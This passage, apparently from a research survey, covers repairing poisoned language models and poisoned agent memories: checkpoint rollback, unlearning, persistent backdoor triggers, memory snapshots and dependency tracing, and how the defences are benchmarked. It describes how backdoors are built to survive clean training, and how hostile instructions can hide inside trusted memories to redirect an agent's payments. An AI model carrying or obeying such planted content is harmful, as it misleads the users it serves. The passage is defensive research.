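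Such attempts are easy to find because they are crude. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run on email and chat messages to find links to an assistant that include a prompt with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". If a matching email is unopened, its link has not yet done any harm. A separate search lists the users who clicked such a link, whose assistants may already have given biased advice. A company could avoid both searches by wording its request differently.

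The searches also cover at most the past 30 days, but a saved memory can last much longer. For anything older, Microsoft advises users to open their assistant's list of saved memories and delete entries they do not remember creating. This works for a line that praises an unfamiliar company, but a false address for one of the user's actual suppliers would be much harder to spot.

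## Removing poison from a trained model

The developer of a poisoned model can return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain without the poisoned examples, edit the parameters, or keep training on clean data. The right choice depends mostly on how much the developer knows about the poison. A model has no equivalent of an assistant's list of saved memories, where a user who finds a planted recommendation can delete it.

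### Going back to a clean checkpoint

If the developer has a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any poisoned data, rolling back to it is the surest repair. The developer then removes the poison from the remaining data and repeats the rest of the training. The amount of retraining depends on when the first poisoned example entered training, which may be long before the backdoor began to work.

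Suppose N poisoned documents lie at random positions in a pretraining run. They divide the run into N + 1 stretches with the same average length, so on average the first document comes

1 / (N + 1)

of the way through. A single document would leave half the run clean on average. With 250 documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, the first comes 1/251 of the way through, or at about 0.4%. A developer who discovers the backdoor at the end of training then has to repeat about 99.6% of the run.

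There may not even be a checkpoint from the clean part. The chance that the first share x of the run contains no poison is

(1 − x)^N

With 250 poisoned documents and a checkpoint after every 1% of training, the first checkpoint has an 8% chance of being clean. The checkpoint at 5% has a chance of about three in a million.

The developer could settle for a checkpoint trained on a little of the poison. A tenth of the way through the run, the model would have been trained on about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor in the pretraining experiments. Resuming from there on clean data would probably prevent that backdoor, but it would save only a tenth of the run, and the developer could no longer be sure that the model was clean.

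Rollback requires much less retraining when the poison entered late in training. If it was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) tested an even more favourable case in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which the defender knows exactly when the attack happened. They trained small neural networks from scratch to control electric-vehicle chargers and solar inverters on a simulated power grid. The attacker replaced the correct answers in the training data during epochs 900 to 949 of a planned 3,000, where an epoch is a block of 25 batches. Training then stopped, and the poisoned network went into use. In the simulation, it made the chargers draw 500 kilowatts, compared with 27 for a clean network.

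To repair the network, the researchers restored the checkpoint from just before epoch 900 and reran 50 epochs on clean data. This took two seconds for the charger network and brought the load back to 27 kilowatts. Full retraining took 3,000 epochs, 60 times as many. Averaged over both kinds of device, the share of outputs that broke a physical limit fell from 34.2% to 2.8% after the rollback, compared with 0.9% after full retraining. The rollback's higher rate may simply reflect its shorter training.

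Haider and colleagues point out that operators often discover such attacks weeks or months later. By then, the operator may have deleted the checkpoint under a routine storage policy, or the attacker may have tampered with it.

A developer can also plan for repairs by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, much as Levine and Feizi do for their voting certificate. After an attack, only the models whose parts contained poison need retraining. But Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) show in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* that with 20 parts, 150 affected examples are enough to make this approach inefficient. If those examples are spread at random, the chance that even one part stays clean is below 1%. The method would save more retraining if the developer kept all the data from one supplier in the same part, since poison from that supplier would then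 affect only one model.

### When some of the poison is missed

Retraining doesn't help if the poison is still in the data. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) measured what happens when a developer finds only some of it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned pictures, at most 2% of the training data, to plant backdoors in image classifiers. A small pattern of white pixels made the classifier choose the attacker's class. The defender then received between 10% and 100% of the poisoned pictures and tried to repair the model.

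The researchers counted a test picture with the trigger as healed if the repaired model classified it correctly. They reported the results as a percentage of what retraining achieves when the defender removes all the poison.

| Repair | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the examples found | 40.68% | +0.04% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, an earlier method | 83.41% | −5.68% |
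| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41% |

Retraining's average score of 40.68% overstates how well it works when the defender has found only some of the poison. The average includes runs in which the defender had found all of it, where retraining scores 100% by definition. Without those runs, the average would be about 34%, compared with 18.24% for a model with no repair. Retraining scores this low because the poison the defender misses can be enough for a complete attack. If the defender finds half of 1,000 poisoned pictures, 500 remain, which was enough in the same tests.

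Potion and the earlier method avoid this problem by editing the parameters directly. There is no further training in which the missed examples could plant the backdoor again. For each parameter, the software estimates its importance F to the poisoned examples found and its importance D to the training data as a whole. If F is greater than αD, it multiplies the parameter by

min(λD / F, 1)

The constant α controls how many parameters change, and λ controls how much they change. The missed poison has little effect on D because it makes up a small share of the data.

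This kind of editing can damage the model. If the estimate of D is wrongly close to zero, the software shrinks a parameter that the model needs. Schoepf and colleagues reduced the damage with a measure of importance that produces fewer extreme values. They also found a way to set α without knowing how much poison there is. The software edits more and more of the model until the model gives the attacker's answer on the known poisoned pictures only a fifth as often as before. It stops there because some of those pictures really belong to the attacker's class, and the model should still recognise them.

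Potion healed less of the poison in harder tests. It healed 80.78% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and 70.83% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One known poisoned picture was enough to heal 68.01% in the original tests but had no effect when the trigger moved between corners. The tests also excluded pictures that were only mislabeled, because these share no trigger that a repair could remove. All the tests used image classifiers, so they do not show how well the method would work on a language model.

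### Tracing one bad output to its causes

A developer may not know any of the poisoned examples and may have only one input that the deployed model got badly wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from such an input and search for the training examples responsible. They use an influence function, which estimates how strongly each training example contributed to the model's answer:

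influence(i) = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(i)

The two gradients, ∇L, measure how small changes to the parameters would alter the model's loss on the test input and on training example i. The matrix H measures how the gradient of the training loss changes with the parameters.

These scores alone are not accurate enough. With EK-FAC, a leading way of calculating them, retraining without the suspected examples removed the attack in only three of six tests. Δ-Influence therefore looks at how the scores change:

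1. The software calculates the influence of every training example on the bad output.
2. It gives the test picture a random label and alters the picture itself, for instance by blurring or rotating it.
3. It calculates the scores again. The scores of poisoned examples tend to fall sharply, because the change has broken the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. Clean examples show no consistent pattern.
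4. It repeats this with other alterations and flags the examples whose scores fall sharply almost every time.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on two sets of 50,000 small images. One attack added a visible patch, and another added a barely visible pattern across the whole image. The third, called Witches' Brew, left every label correct and targeted a single test image.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned pictures | Share found | Share of flagged pictures that were poisoned |
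|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole-picture pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, whole-picture pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

The attack success rate was below 5% in all six tests after retraining without the flagged pictures. Most of the flagged pictures were clean, though. To find the 500 poisoned pictures in the first row, the software flagged about 3,760. Discarding so many clean pictures reduced accuracy only slightly here, but it might reduce it more in a dataset with few examples of each subject.

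Removing less than a fifth of the poisoned examples was enough to stop the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. When the researchers removed the other four fifths instead, the attack still succeeded every time, because a few examples had done nearly all the damage. For the attack that used a pattern covering the whole picture, a repair had to remove almost every poisoned example.

Starting from a bad output was also more reliable than starting from a known poisoned example. In the same Witches' Brew test, starting from a poisoned example found only 8.4% of the poison and left the attack fully effective.

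Li and colleagues then used the same set of flagged pictures to compare ways of removing their influence. Retraining from scratch worked well, and so did continuing to train the existing model on the remaining data, which takes less compute. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the poison but reduced accuracy much more, because it also erased what the model had learned from clean pictures flagged by mistake.

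Retraining did so badly in *Potion* because the defender there made a different kind of mistake, missing poison but never flagging a clean picture. Δ-Influence usually found the poison that mattered but also flagged many clean pictures. Missed poison harms retraining much more than false alarms do, and the reverse is true of editing the parameters. A developer who plans to retrain should therefore err towards flagging too much. For instance, if provenance records trace several poisoned examples to one supplier, it makes sense to drop everything from that supplier.

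Δ-Influence requires the complete training set and has to score every example in it, which would take a lot of computation for a pretraining corpus. Like the audits of agent memory, it also cannot start until somebody notices a bad output.

### Reversing the training

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It raises the model's loss on the poisoned examples, in the hope that the model will unlearn them:

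new parameters = old parameters + α · Σ ∇L(poisoned example)

Here α sets the size of each step. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tried this on nine language models of up to 13 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to summarise documents. The poison had no trigger and trained the models to reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change facts or portray social groups unfairly.

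The software first selected the 20% of training examples with the most influence. It then searched these for signs of poison, such as a negative summary of a positive article, and ran up to 50 steps of gradient ascent on the examples it flagged. It restored an earlier checkpoint if summary quality on clean documents fell below 95% of its original level.

With 10% of the data poisoned, gradient ascent removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and barely affected the quality of ordinary summaries. Retraining without the detected examples scored 100%. This looks more like a reference value than a measurement, because it is exactly 100% for every kind of poison even though the detector missed some examples.

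The paper's introduction describes the repair as four to six times more efficient than retraining, but in its results the repair took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, not counting the time to find the poison. The difference was larger for the bigger models, which took about eight minutes to repair and several hours to retrain. Poisoned models had also started copying more sentences from the source document. Unlearning largely restored their habit of paraphrasing, and the abstract's figure of up to 96% refers to this recovery.

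Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an adaptive attacker who spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence. The detector's recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. According to the paper's introduction, 78% to 82% of the damage was still reversible under adaptive attacks, but the detailed results give 89% to 91%.

The power-grid experiments show why a model can appear free of poison and still be unsafe. Gradient ascent moves the model away from the attacker's answers but not toward any particular alternative. After standard gradient ascent followed by 1,500 epochs of clean training, the networks no longer reproduced the poisoned answers and were nearly as accurate as before. But 18.7% of their outputs still broke physical limits, and the chargers drew 115 kilowatts instead of 27.

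Haider and colleagues cut the violations to 1.4% by adding a penalty for physically impossible outputs. They attribute the standard version's failure to omitting the penalty during the ascent. But that version also omitted it from the clean training that followed, although the original training had included it, so the experiment does not show which omission caused the problem. Most language tasks have no such penalty, because there is no formula for whether a summary is fair.

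Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic about unlearning in general. According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 study found that existing methods failed to remove Witches' Brew even when given every poisoned example, and that only retraining without any of those examples worked. Li and colleagues found the attack easier to remove, but one of the five methods they compared failed to remove poison reliably, and two others worked but considerably reduced accuracy.

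Proofs of successful unlearning exist, but only for simple models. Warnecke and colleagues calculate a single parameter update that approximates the effect of correcting wrong labels or features in the training data. For models such as logistic regression, they prove a limit on how far the result can differ from a model retrained on the corrected data. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Even a perfect guarantee would only make unlearning as good as retraining without the known poison, which is not enough if undetected poison remains in the data.

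### Training further on clean data

The repair that requires the least knowledge is to keep training on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived safety training, but others fade, including the simple ones Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on how the attacker made it. They considered an attacker who releases a poisoned model for others to adapt. The model refused to judge whether a film review was positive when the trigger was present. The researchers first fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, the best case for a defender because the data matches the poisoned task. They then trained it on programming and mathematics, mixing in some of the clean reviews. The table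 shows the attack success rate at each point.

| Model and backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct edit of the parameters | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fixed trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, direct edit of the parameters | 49% | 53% | 55% |
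| Llama-3.2-1B, trigger designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The persistent trigger survived clean training because the attacker had chosen it so that learning the legitimate task also reinforces the backdoor. A test with only the fixed trigger would have made clean training look like an excellent repair.

Anyone who adapts such a model therefore has to choose between weakening the backdoor and preserving the model's original skill. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round on the Qwen model, the attack success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell to about 81%. With the reviews included, accuracy was about 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Freezing some of the parameters preserved both the model's skill with reviews and the backdoor, and left the model poor at programming.

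A detector that examined the model's activations recognised 99% of the inputs containing the persistent trigger. An operator could use it to block those inputs without removing the backdoor, but it would also block 10% of legitimate inputs.

These models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker controlled their training before release. An attacker who can only plant web pages has far less opportunity to tune a trigger this way. Even so, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues created through poisoned pretraining data alone survived clean post-training.

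### What no repair can undo

Repairing a model does not undo what it has already done. If the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example replaces its backdoored loan model, the fraudulent applicants still have their loans. If the bank kept the applications, it can run them through the new model and review those that get a different answer, though this may not recover the money.

Rolling back the poisoned model does not fix other models trained on its outputs, so those need separate repairs. Phantom Transfer showed that deleting visibly suspicious outputs would not necessarily protect a model trained on the rest. The developer needs a record of which datasets contain the poisoned model's outputs and which models trained on those datasets, including models that other companies built.

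## Rolling back an agent's memory, and the work that is lost

An operator can restore an agent's memory by copying back an old version, which is usually quick and needs no retraining. The agent loses everything it has learned since the operator saved that version.

### What a full rollback costs

In the earlier example, an agent's memory held a false payment address for Northfield, the user's supplier. Suppose the agent writes 40 memories a day and its software saves a snapshot of the whole memory every evening. The false address enters on day 3, so the last clean snapshot is from the end of day 2. On day 24 the agent pays an invoice to that address, and the user discovers the mistake the same evening. Rolling back to the end of day 2 removes the false address, but it also discards the other 879 memories written over those 22 days.

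The average loss is

entries discarded = w × (d + (s − 1)/2 + u)

where w is the number of memories written per day and d is the number of days from entry to discovery, counting both. Snapshots are s days apart, and the poison may have entered up to u days earlier than the operator thinks. The table changes one part of the example at a time and assumes that the agent was already in use before day 1.

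| Situation | Entries discarded |
|---|---|
| Daily snapshots, discovery on day 24 | 880 |
| A snapshot after every entry | 841 to 880 |
| Weekly snapshots | 880 to 1,120, on average 1,000 |
| Discovery on day 10 | 320 |
| Discovery on day 3 | 40 |
| The poison may have entered up to a week earlier | 1,160 |

Discovering the poison early saves far more memories than taking frequent snapshots. In this case, a snapshot after every entry would save at most 39 memories, while discovering the poison a week sooner would save 280.

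Even if every entry has a timestamp, the timestamps may not show when the memory was poisoned. When an agent condenses its memory, it may copy a false claim into a new entry with a new date. An operator who trusts that date may restore a snapshot that already contains the false claim, and so lose the work done since the snapshot without removing the poison.

The operator can also set the 880 entries aside, inspect them, and restore the good ones. At half a minute each, reading them would take more than seven hours.

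The advantage of rollback over more selective methods is that it removes every memory derived from the poison, even if nobody knows which ones those are. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* notes that restoring a whole snapshot does not require a record of how entries descend from one another. The survey also warns that restoration can conflict with an erasure request made after the snapshot. If the user asked the agent on day 10 to delete a medical detail, restoring the snapshot from day 2 may bring it back. The restored agent will also have forgotten the legitimate work it did after the snapshot. If its memory was the only record that it paid another supplier on day 15, it might pay that supplier again.

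### Snapshots after every write

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's whole memory each time the agent writes to it, along with a short description of what changed and when. The system works with Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building agents. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something. The software then searches the descriptions by wording and by meaning, merges the two rankings, refines the order with another model, and restores the snapshot that matches best. After that, the agent can read only the restored version.

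Su and colleagues tested whether an agent that had already received later information could answer as if it never had. They report substantially better results than with methods that relied only on instructing the model or changing retrieval. Their tests used long conversations in which facts changed. Someone who wants to undo a change has to be able to describe it, and the victim of a hidden attack may not know what happened or when.

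Saving the whole memory at every write also takes space. An agent that starts with an empty memory and makes 960 entries in 24 days would accumulate about 461,000 stored copies of entries. This is practical for short text notes, and it makes restoration fast.

Other tools undo less. Google's Vertex AI keeps earlier versions of individual memories, which a developer can restore by version number. If the false Northfield address had overwritten the true one, restoring the earlier version would repair that entry without losing any others, but it would not change memories derived from the false address. The Agent Development Kit's own rewind function covers a single session and does not change information stored for the user across sessions. OpenAI's toolkit for agents can remove recent items from a session's history.

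### Setting targets for recovery

People who run databases often set two targets for recovering from a failure. The recovery-point objective is the largest amount of recent work they are prepared to lose, measured in time. The recovery-time objective is the longest they are prepared to wait for the system to work again.

When a disk fails, somebody usually notices at once, so daily backups are enough to meet a one-day recovery-point objective. But poisoning starts doing damage long before anyone notices. In the Northfield example, the operator took daily snapshots and still lost 22 days of memories. To keep the loss to seven days, the operator would have needed to discover the poison by day 9.

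The operator also has to keep snapshots for longer than it is likely to take to discover the poisoning. If the operator had deleted snapshots after 14 days, the last clean one would have been gone on day 16, eight days before anyone needed it.

Copying the files back takes only a small part of the recovery time. Before the agent can safely run again, somebody has to find the poisoned memories, choose a snapshot from before they were added, and check whether the same source planted anything else. An operator who wants to recover quickly therefore needs good records of where memories came from as well as fast storage.

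### Completed tasks and outside actions

Restoring the memory does not correct the work the agent has already done with it. If the agent completed ten tasks a day, it finished 220 between when the false address was stored and when it was discovered. With a log of which memories each task retrieved, the operator could check only the tasks that used the address or something derived from it, rather than all 220. The operator should also save a copy of the poisoned memory before rolling back, because it may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

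Some of those tasks will have changed things outside the agent's control. The operator can correct a draft report, but the bank may not return a payment, and a stranger who has read an email will still know what it said. For actions like these, software can at most trigger a compensating action, such as cancelling an order or requesting a refund.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between reverting a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world. They classified 435 works related to agents with persistent memory by the operations each one covers.

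| Operation | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 |
| Updating them | 127 |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 |
| Forgetting them | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

The 27 works include all three kinds of rollback, and Ding and colleagues consider reversing outside effects even rarer. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, so the exact share matters less than the large difference between retrieval and rollback. The count also shows only whether a work offers some form of rollback, not how well it would work after an attack. Two well-known benchmarks for agents that take actions, AppWorld and τ-bench, test whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

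### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

Selective repair would delete the false Northfield address and leave the other 879 entries alone. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do this themselves. In each of 310 cases, an agent meets hostile content during an ordinary task and may store it. If it does, the researchers copy the poisoned memory. They use one copy to test whether the poison causes harm in a later task. With the other, they give the agent a neutral request to repair its memory, without identifying the poison.

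They ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. In cases where the agent had stored the poison, it removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time on average, and preserved all the legitimate memories that the test required 62.5% of the time. It did both in only 56.1% of these cases. In 30.2% it removed the poison but lost at least one required memory, in 6.4% it kept both the required memories and the poison, and in 7.3% it failed on both counts.

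An agent fails the preservation test if it loses even one required memory, so the 37.5% figure is not the share of legitimate memories lost. But an agent that deletes the record of a user's allergy along with a false address has not made a good repair, and a test that measured only the removal of poison would miss this.

The results depended heavily on the combination of software. The table shows how often the agents succeeded at both parts of the repair with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

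| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0 with linked entries | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-Mem | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-Mem had the best result with OpenClaw and the worst with HERMES, even though both agents used the same language model. An operator therefore cannot judge how well a memory system can be repaired without testing it in the agent that will use it.

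Chen and colleagues ran each case once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A language model judged most of the outcomes and agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500. The repair also started from the memory as it was just after the poisoning. It would probably be harder if the agent had spent three weeks writing new memories based on the false one.

### Poison inside a true memory

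Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format in which different memory systems could exchange entries. Each entry can carry a field for its source. To test whether this field helps after an attack, Munirathinam planted 30 poisoned entries in a memory and compared seven recovery procedures. The score for each procedure was

recovery = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

where E is the share of poison removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the poison stays away afterwards. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean, which is low if either E or U is low. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the whole memory scores zero because U is zero.

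Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, but a procedure could get about that score and still lose many useful memories, for example if it removed 80% of the poison, kept any of it from returning, and preserved only 53% of the useful memories. A set of detectors that inspected the entries' content scored only 0.036, because this poison consisted of plausible statements without the signs they looked for.

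Deleting memories by source removed four of the five kinds of poison, including laundered memories, which hide their hostile origin, and procedures with a hostile step. It failed on the fifth kind, instructions embedded in true memories from trusted sources. For example, a trusted entry might contain both the fact that Northfield delivers on Tuesdays and an instruction to send its invoices to a new payment address. Nothing in the source field would mark the entry for deletion, and deleting the whole entry anyway would also lose the delivery day.

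When an entry mixed useful and hostile content, every automatic method failed except those that destroyed the useful memory too. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets suspicious entries aside for a person, who then has to split the sentence and decide which half to keep. Munirathinam suggests that software might eventually remove only the hostile part, but it would first have to recognise that part.

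Munirathinam created both the format and the benchmark used to test it, and acknowledges this as a limitation. The best procedure relied on the field that the format provides. The result shows that accurate source labels help with recovery, but an independent test would have to establish how often real systems record them correctly and how much useful material those systems would lose by deleting everything that came from outside.

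### Following the poison through later work

Deleting the original entry leaves behind whatever the agent did with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a method that follows these consequences and repairs only what depends on the faulty memory. It starts after someone has identified the memory, perhaps with an audit such as MemAudit, and has five steps:

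1. **Build a graph.** The software links each memory, claim, plan, tool call, result and answer to the things that it was based on. It takes these links from a log that the agent wrote while working.
2. **Trace the effects.** Starting from the faulty memory, it follows the links to everything that may depend on it. A step that merely happened later does not count.
3. **Check for other support.** It keeps an affected claim, plan or memory if an unaffected source also supports it.
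4. **Plan the repair.** It deletes the faulty memory and isolates unsupported derived memories that still contain a telltale detail from it, such as a number or date. It also marks unsupported steps in the agent's work as invalid and selects those that the final answer needs.
5. **Replay the selected steps.** The agent repeats them in their original order with the repaired memory, then writes a new answer.

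For Northfield, the software would trace the false address from the stored note to the payment plan and the payment. It would keep a claim about the amount owed if that claim came from the genuine invoice. The agent would then look up the address again and produce a corrected plan. It could not recover the money, and it would need a way to cancel or offset the first payment before repeating it.

The check for other support is lenient because one unaffected source is enough to preserve a whole step. If the payment plan took its amount from the genuine invoice and its payee from the poisoned memory, the software might keep the plan because of the invoice, even though the invoice does not support the false address. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a travel plan in which a source supports the destination but not the budget.

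They tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Only 42 of the cases mainly involved poison. The others involved outdated memories, another user's memories, and summaries that distorted the facts. After each successful repair, they restarted the agent with the repaired memory and repeated the last request to see if the error returned. The last column gives the share of all cases in which the answer was right both times.

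| Repair | Right answer | Error returned, among repaired cases | Legitimate memories kept | Model calls per case | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete all retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Let a language model choose what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Follow the dependencies | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
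| Follow the dependencies, replay everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Following the dependencies gave the most correct answers immediately, but more errors came back than when a language model chose the repairs. The language model did slightly better when counting only lasting repairs. Replaying every step gave the most lasting result but took about four times as many model calls as the selective version. The extra calls may well be worth making for an agent that handles payments. Outdated memories were the main reason errors returned, with a recurrence rate of 78.1%, so the average may overstate how often errors from poisoned memories return.

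The experiment provides little evidence on how well the method cleans up derived memories. Of the 143 that might have needed attention, 141 had other support, and the software isolated none of the 143. It deleted the faulty originals in every case, but only because the researchers had specified which ones to delete.

Another test used 50 cases adapted from an existing benchmark. All involved poison, most with several poisoned memories. The method produced a right answer in 68.0% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. Errors returned in 5.9% of the cases it repaired. The next best method had a recurrence rate of only 3.7% even though it left every poisoned memory in place, so a low rate in this test does not prove that the memory is clean.

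The method also requires a complete log. If the agent used the false address without logging that use, the trace stops there and the later effects remain. An operator who starts logging after the attack cannot reliably work out from ordinary text what the false address affected.

### How summaries spread the loss

A summary combines many sources, so one poisoned message can cast doubt on a large amount of good material. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured this effect while studying how to erase private information from an agent's memory. Their system treats everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. If the user asks the agent to forget one source, the system makes every memory derived directly or indirectly from it unreadable.

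If a memory draws on f messages and the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

With p at 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 messages has only 37%. The experiment's results were close to these predictions. When a model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it extracted facts from four messages at a time, forgetting 1% erased 3.8%. Using the smaller groups did not make the agent's answers worse.

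The session summaries lost so much because the model also read earlier summaries when it wrote new ones, so each new summary inherited the sources of the old ones. In the Northfield example, if the agent read the previous day's summary when writing each new one, the false address on day 3 would make every summary from then up to day 24 suspect. Deleting them all would leave some original entries intact, but selective repair would lose much of its advantage over rollback.

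Most of the summaries this rule erases may never have contained the forgotten information, but deleting only the original is not enough. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in conversations recorded by a model with 7 billion parameters, then had the system securely erase the original messages. Someone with all the files and current keys could still recover 67 of the secrets, because the model had copied them into other memories. Under the stricter rule, none could be recovered. They also considered a rule that counts only the three most similar items as sources, but it cannot guarantee erasure, because the model may have copied a detail from another item.

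An agent can recover much of what was lost by rewriting the summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or group of messages. A user who wants a private detail forgotten normally knows which message contains it, but with poison, somebody must first identify the hostile message, or the new summary will repeat the false claim.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a similar problem with procedures that an agent learns from its own work. In a 2026 study by Shang and colleagues, removing the original harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the procedures derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

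### Reading the sources again

An agent that still has the original documents may not need to repair the memories it derived from them. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared several ways of responding when a document turns out to be invalid. Two 7-billion-parameter models drew up medication lists from hospital records, and the system then withdrew a pharmacy record as misfiled. The agent could reread the current records, rebuild all its memories, or recompute only those that depended on the withdrawn record.

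Recomputing only the affected memories took between a fifth and a tenth of the tokens needed to rebuild everything. The saving was smaller when the tokens used to create and use the memories were included. On that measure, the model Qwen2.5 used an average of 1,827 tokens per case when it read the records again, 7,375 with selective repair and 9,717 with a full rebuild. The drug lists were exactly right in 18, 17 and 18 of 20 cases, respectively. No list included a drug that only the withdrawn record supported.

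These records were short. When Chu lengthened them to about 10,000 tokens by adding documents the task did not need, using memory became cheaper than reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of that saving came from the model cutting its notes short. Reading only the relevant sources was still cheapest at every length.

No attacker took part in these tests, and the system knew exactly which record to withdraw. An agent that rereads the web page with Northfield's false address will learn the false address again. The operator has to block that page first, and must have kept the genuine documents so that the agent can learn the correct address from them.

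## How the defences have been tested

Almost every defence described so far comes with a figure for how well it works. These figures measure different things, and some change sharply when researchers repeat the test under other conditions.

### What the numbers measure

| Kind of defence | Usual figures | What they are percentages of |
|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Recall and false-positive rate | Poisoned and clean training examples |
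| Training methods with a certificate | Certified accuracy at a stated budget | Test inputs |
| Other training methods, including rewriting | Attack success rate; accuracy kept | Attack trials; test inputs |
| Model scanners | Recall and false-positive rate | Backdoored and clean models |
| Model repair | Attack success rate afterwards; accuracy kept | Attack trials; test inputs |
| Memory screening and authority rules | Attack success rate; legitimate updates or actions allowed | Attack attempts; legitimate requests |
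| Memory repair | Poison removed; legitimate memories kept | Test cases or stored entries |

An attack success rate and a certificate err in opposite directions. If S is the success rate of the best possible attack within the budget, then

success rate of the attacks tested ≤ S ≤ limit given by the certificate

The share of attacks a defence stops in tests can overstate its strength, while a certificate can understate it. Levine and Feizi's vote certified about a third of test pictures against 20 changes to the training data, and no attack that makes 20 or fewer changes can overturn that result. Zhao and colleagues' harmless backdoor stopped roughly nine in ten attacks on a Llama model, which looks far stronger, but a better attack could overturn it.

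Recall is also a poor guide to whether an attack will still work. Removing less than a fifth of the poison stopped Witches' Brew in one of Li and colleagues' tests, but in Schoepf and colleagues' tests, removing half could leave enough for the attack to succeed completely. The outcome depends on how much poison the attack needs and which poisoned examples produce its effect.

Two attack success rates may not be comparable. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts. For Ahad and colleagues' false policies, the success rate depended heavily on whether the outputs were judged using a language model or a text search.

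### Repeating the attacks under equal conditions

How well a defence can be tested depends on the attacks used against it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) examined four well-known attacks on image classifiers. Two of them, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, aim to make the classifier mislabel one particular picture. The other two plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch. All four alter some training pictures but leave the labels correct.

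The researchers first recreated each attack's original test. They ran 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen network, target picture and set of pictures to poison. The original papers had used as few as ten trials, and two of them had relied mostly or entirely on one pair of classes. In the recreated tests, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

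- Developers routinely flip and crop training pictures at random. With this step added, Feature Collision fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%.
- When the victim trained a more widely used type of network, one of the backdoor attacks fell from 69% to 18%.
- When the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to prepare the poison, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.
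- When the researchers mirrored the target picture, Feature Collision fell to 7%.

The researchers also built a benchmark that applied the same rules to every attack, and added two newer attacks. No colour value in a poisoned picture could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the transfer tests, the victim took a network that somebody else had trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trained a new network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset of 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned.

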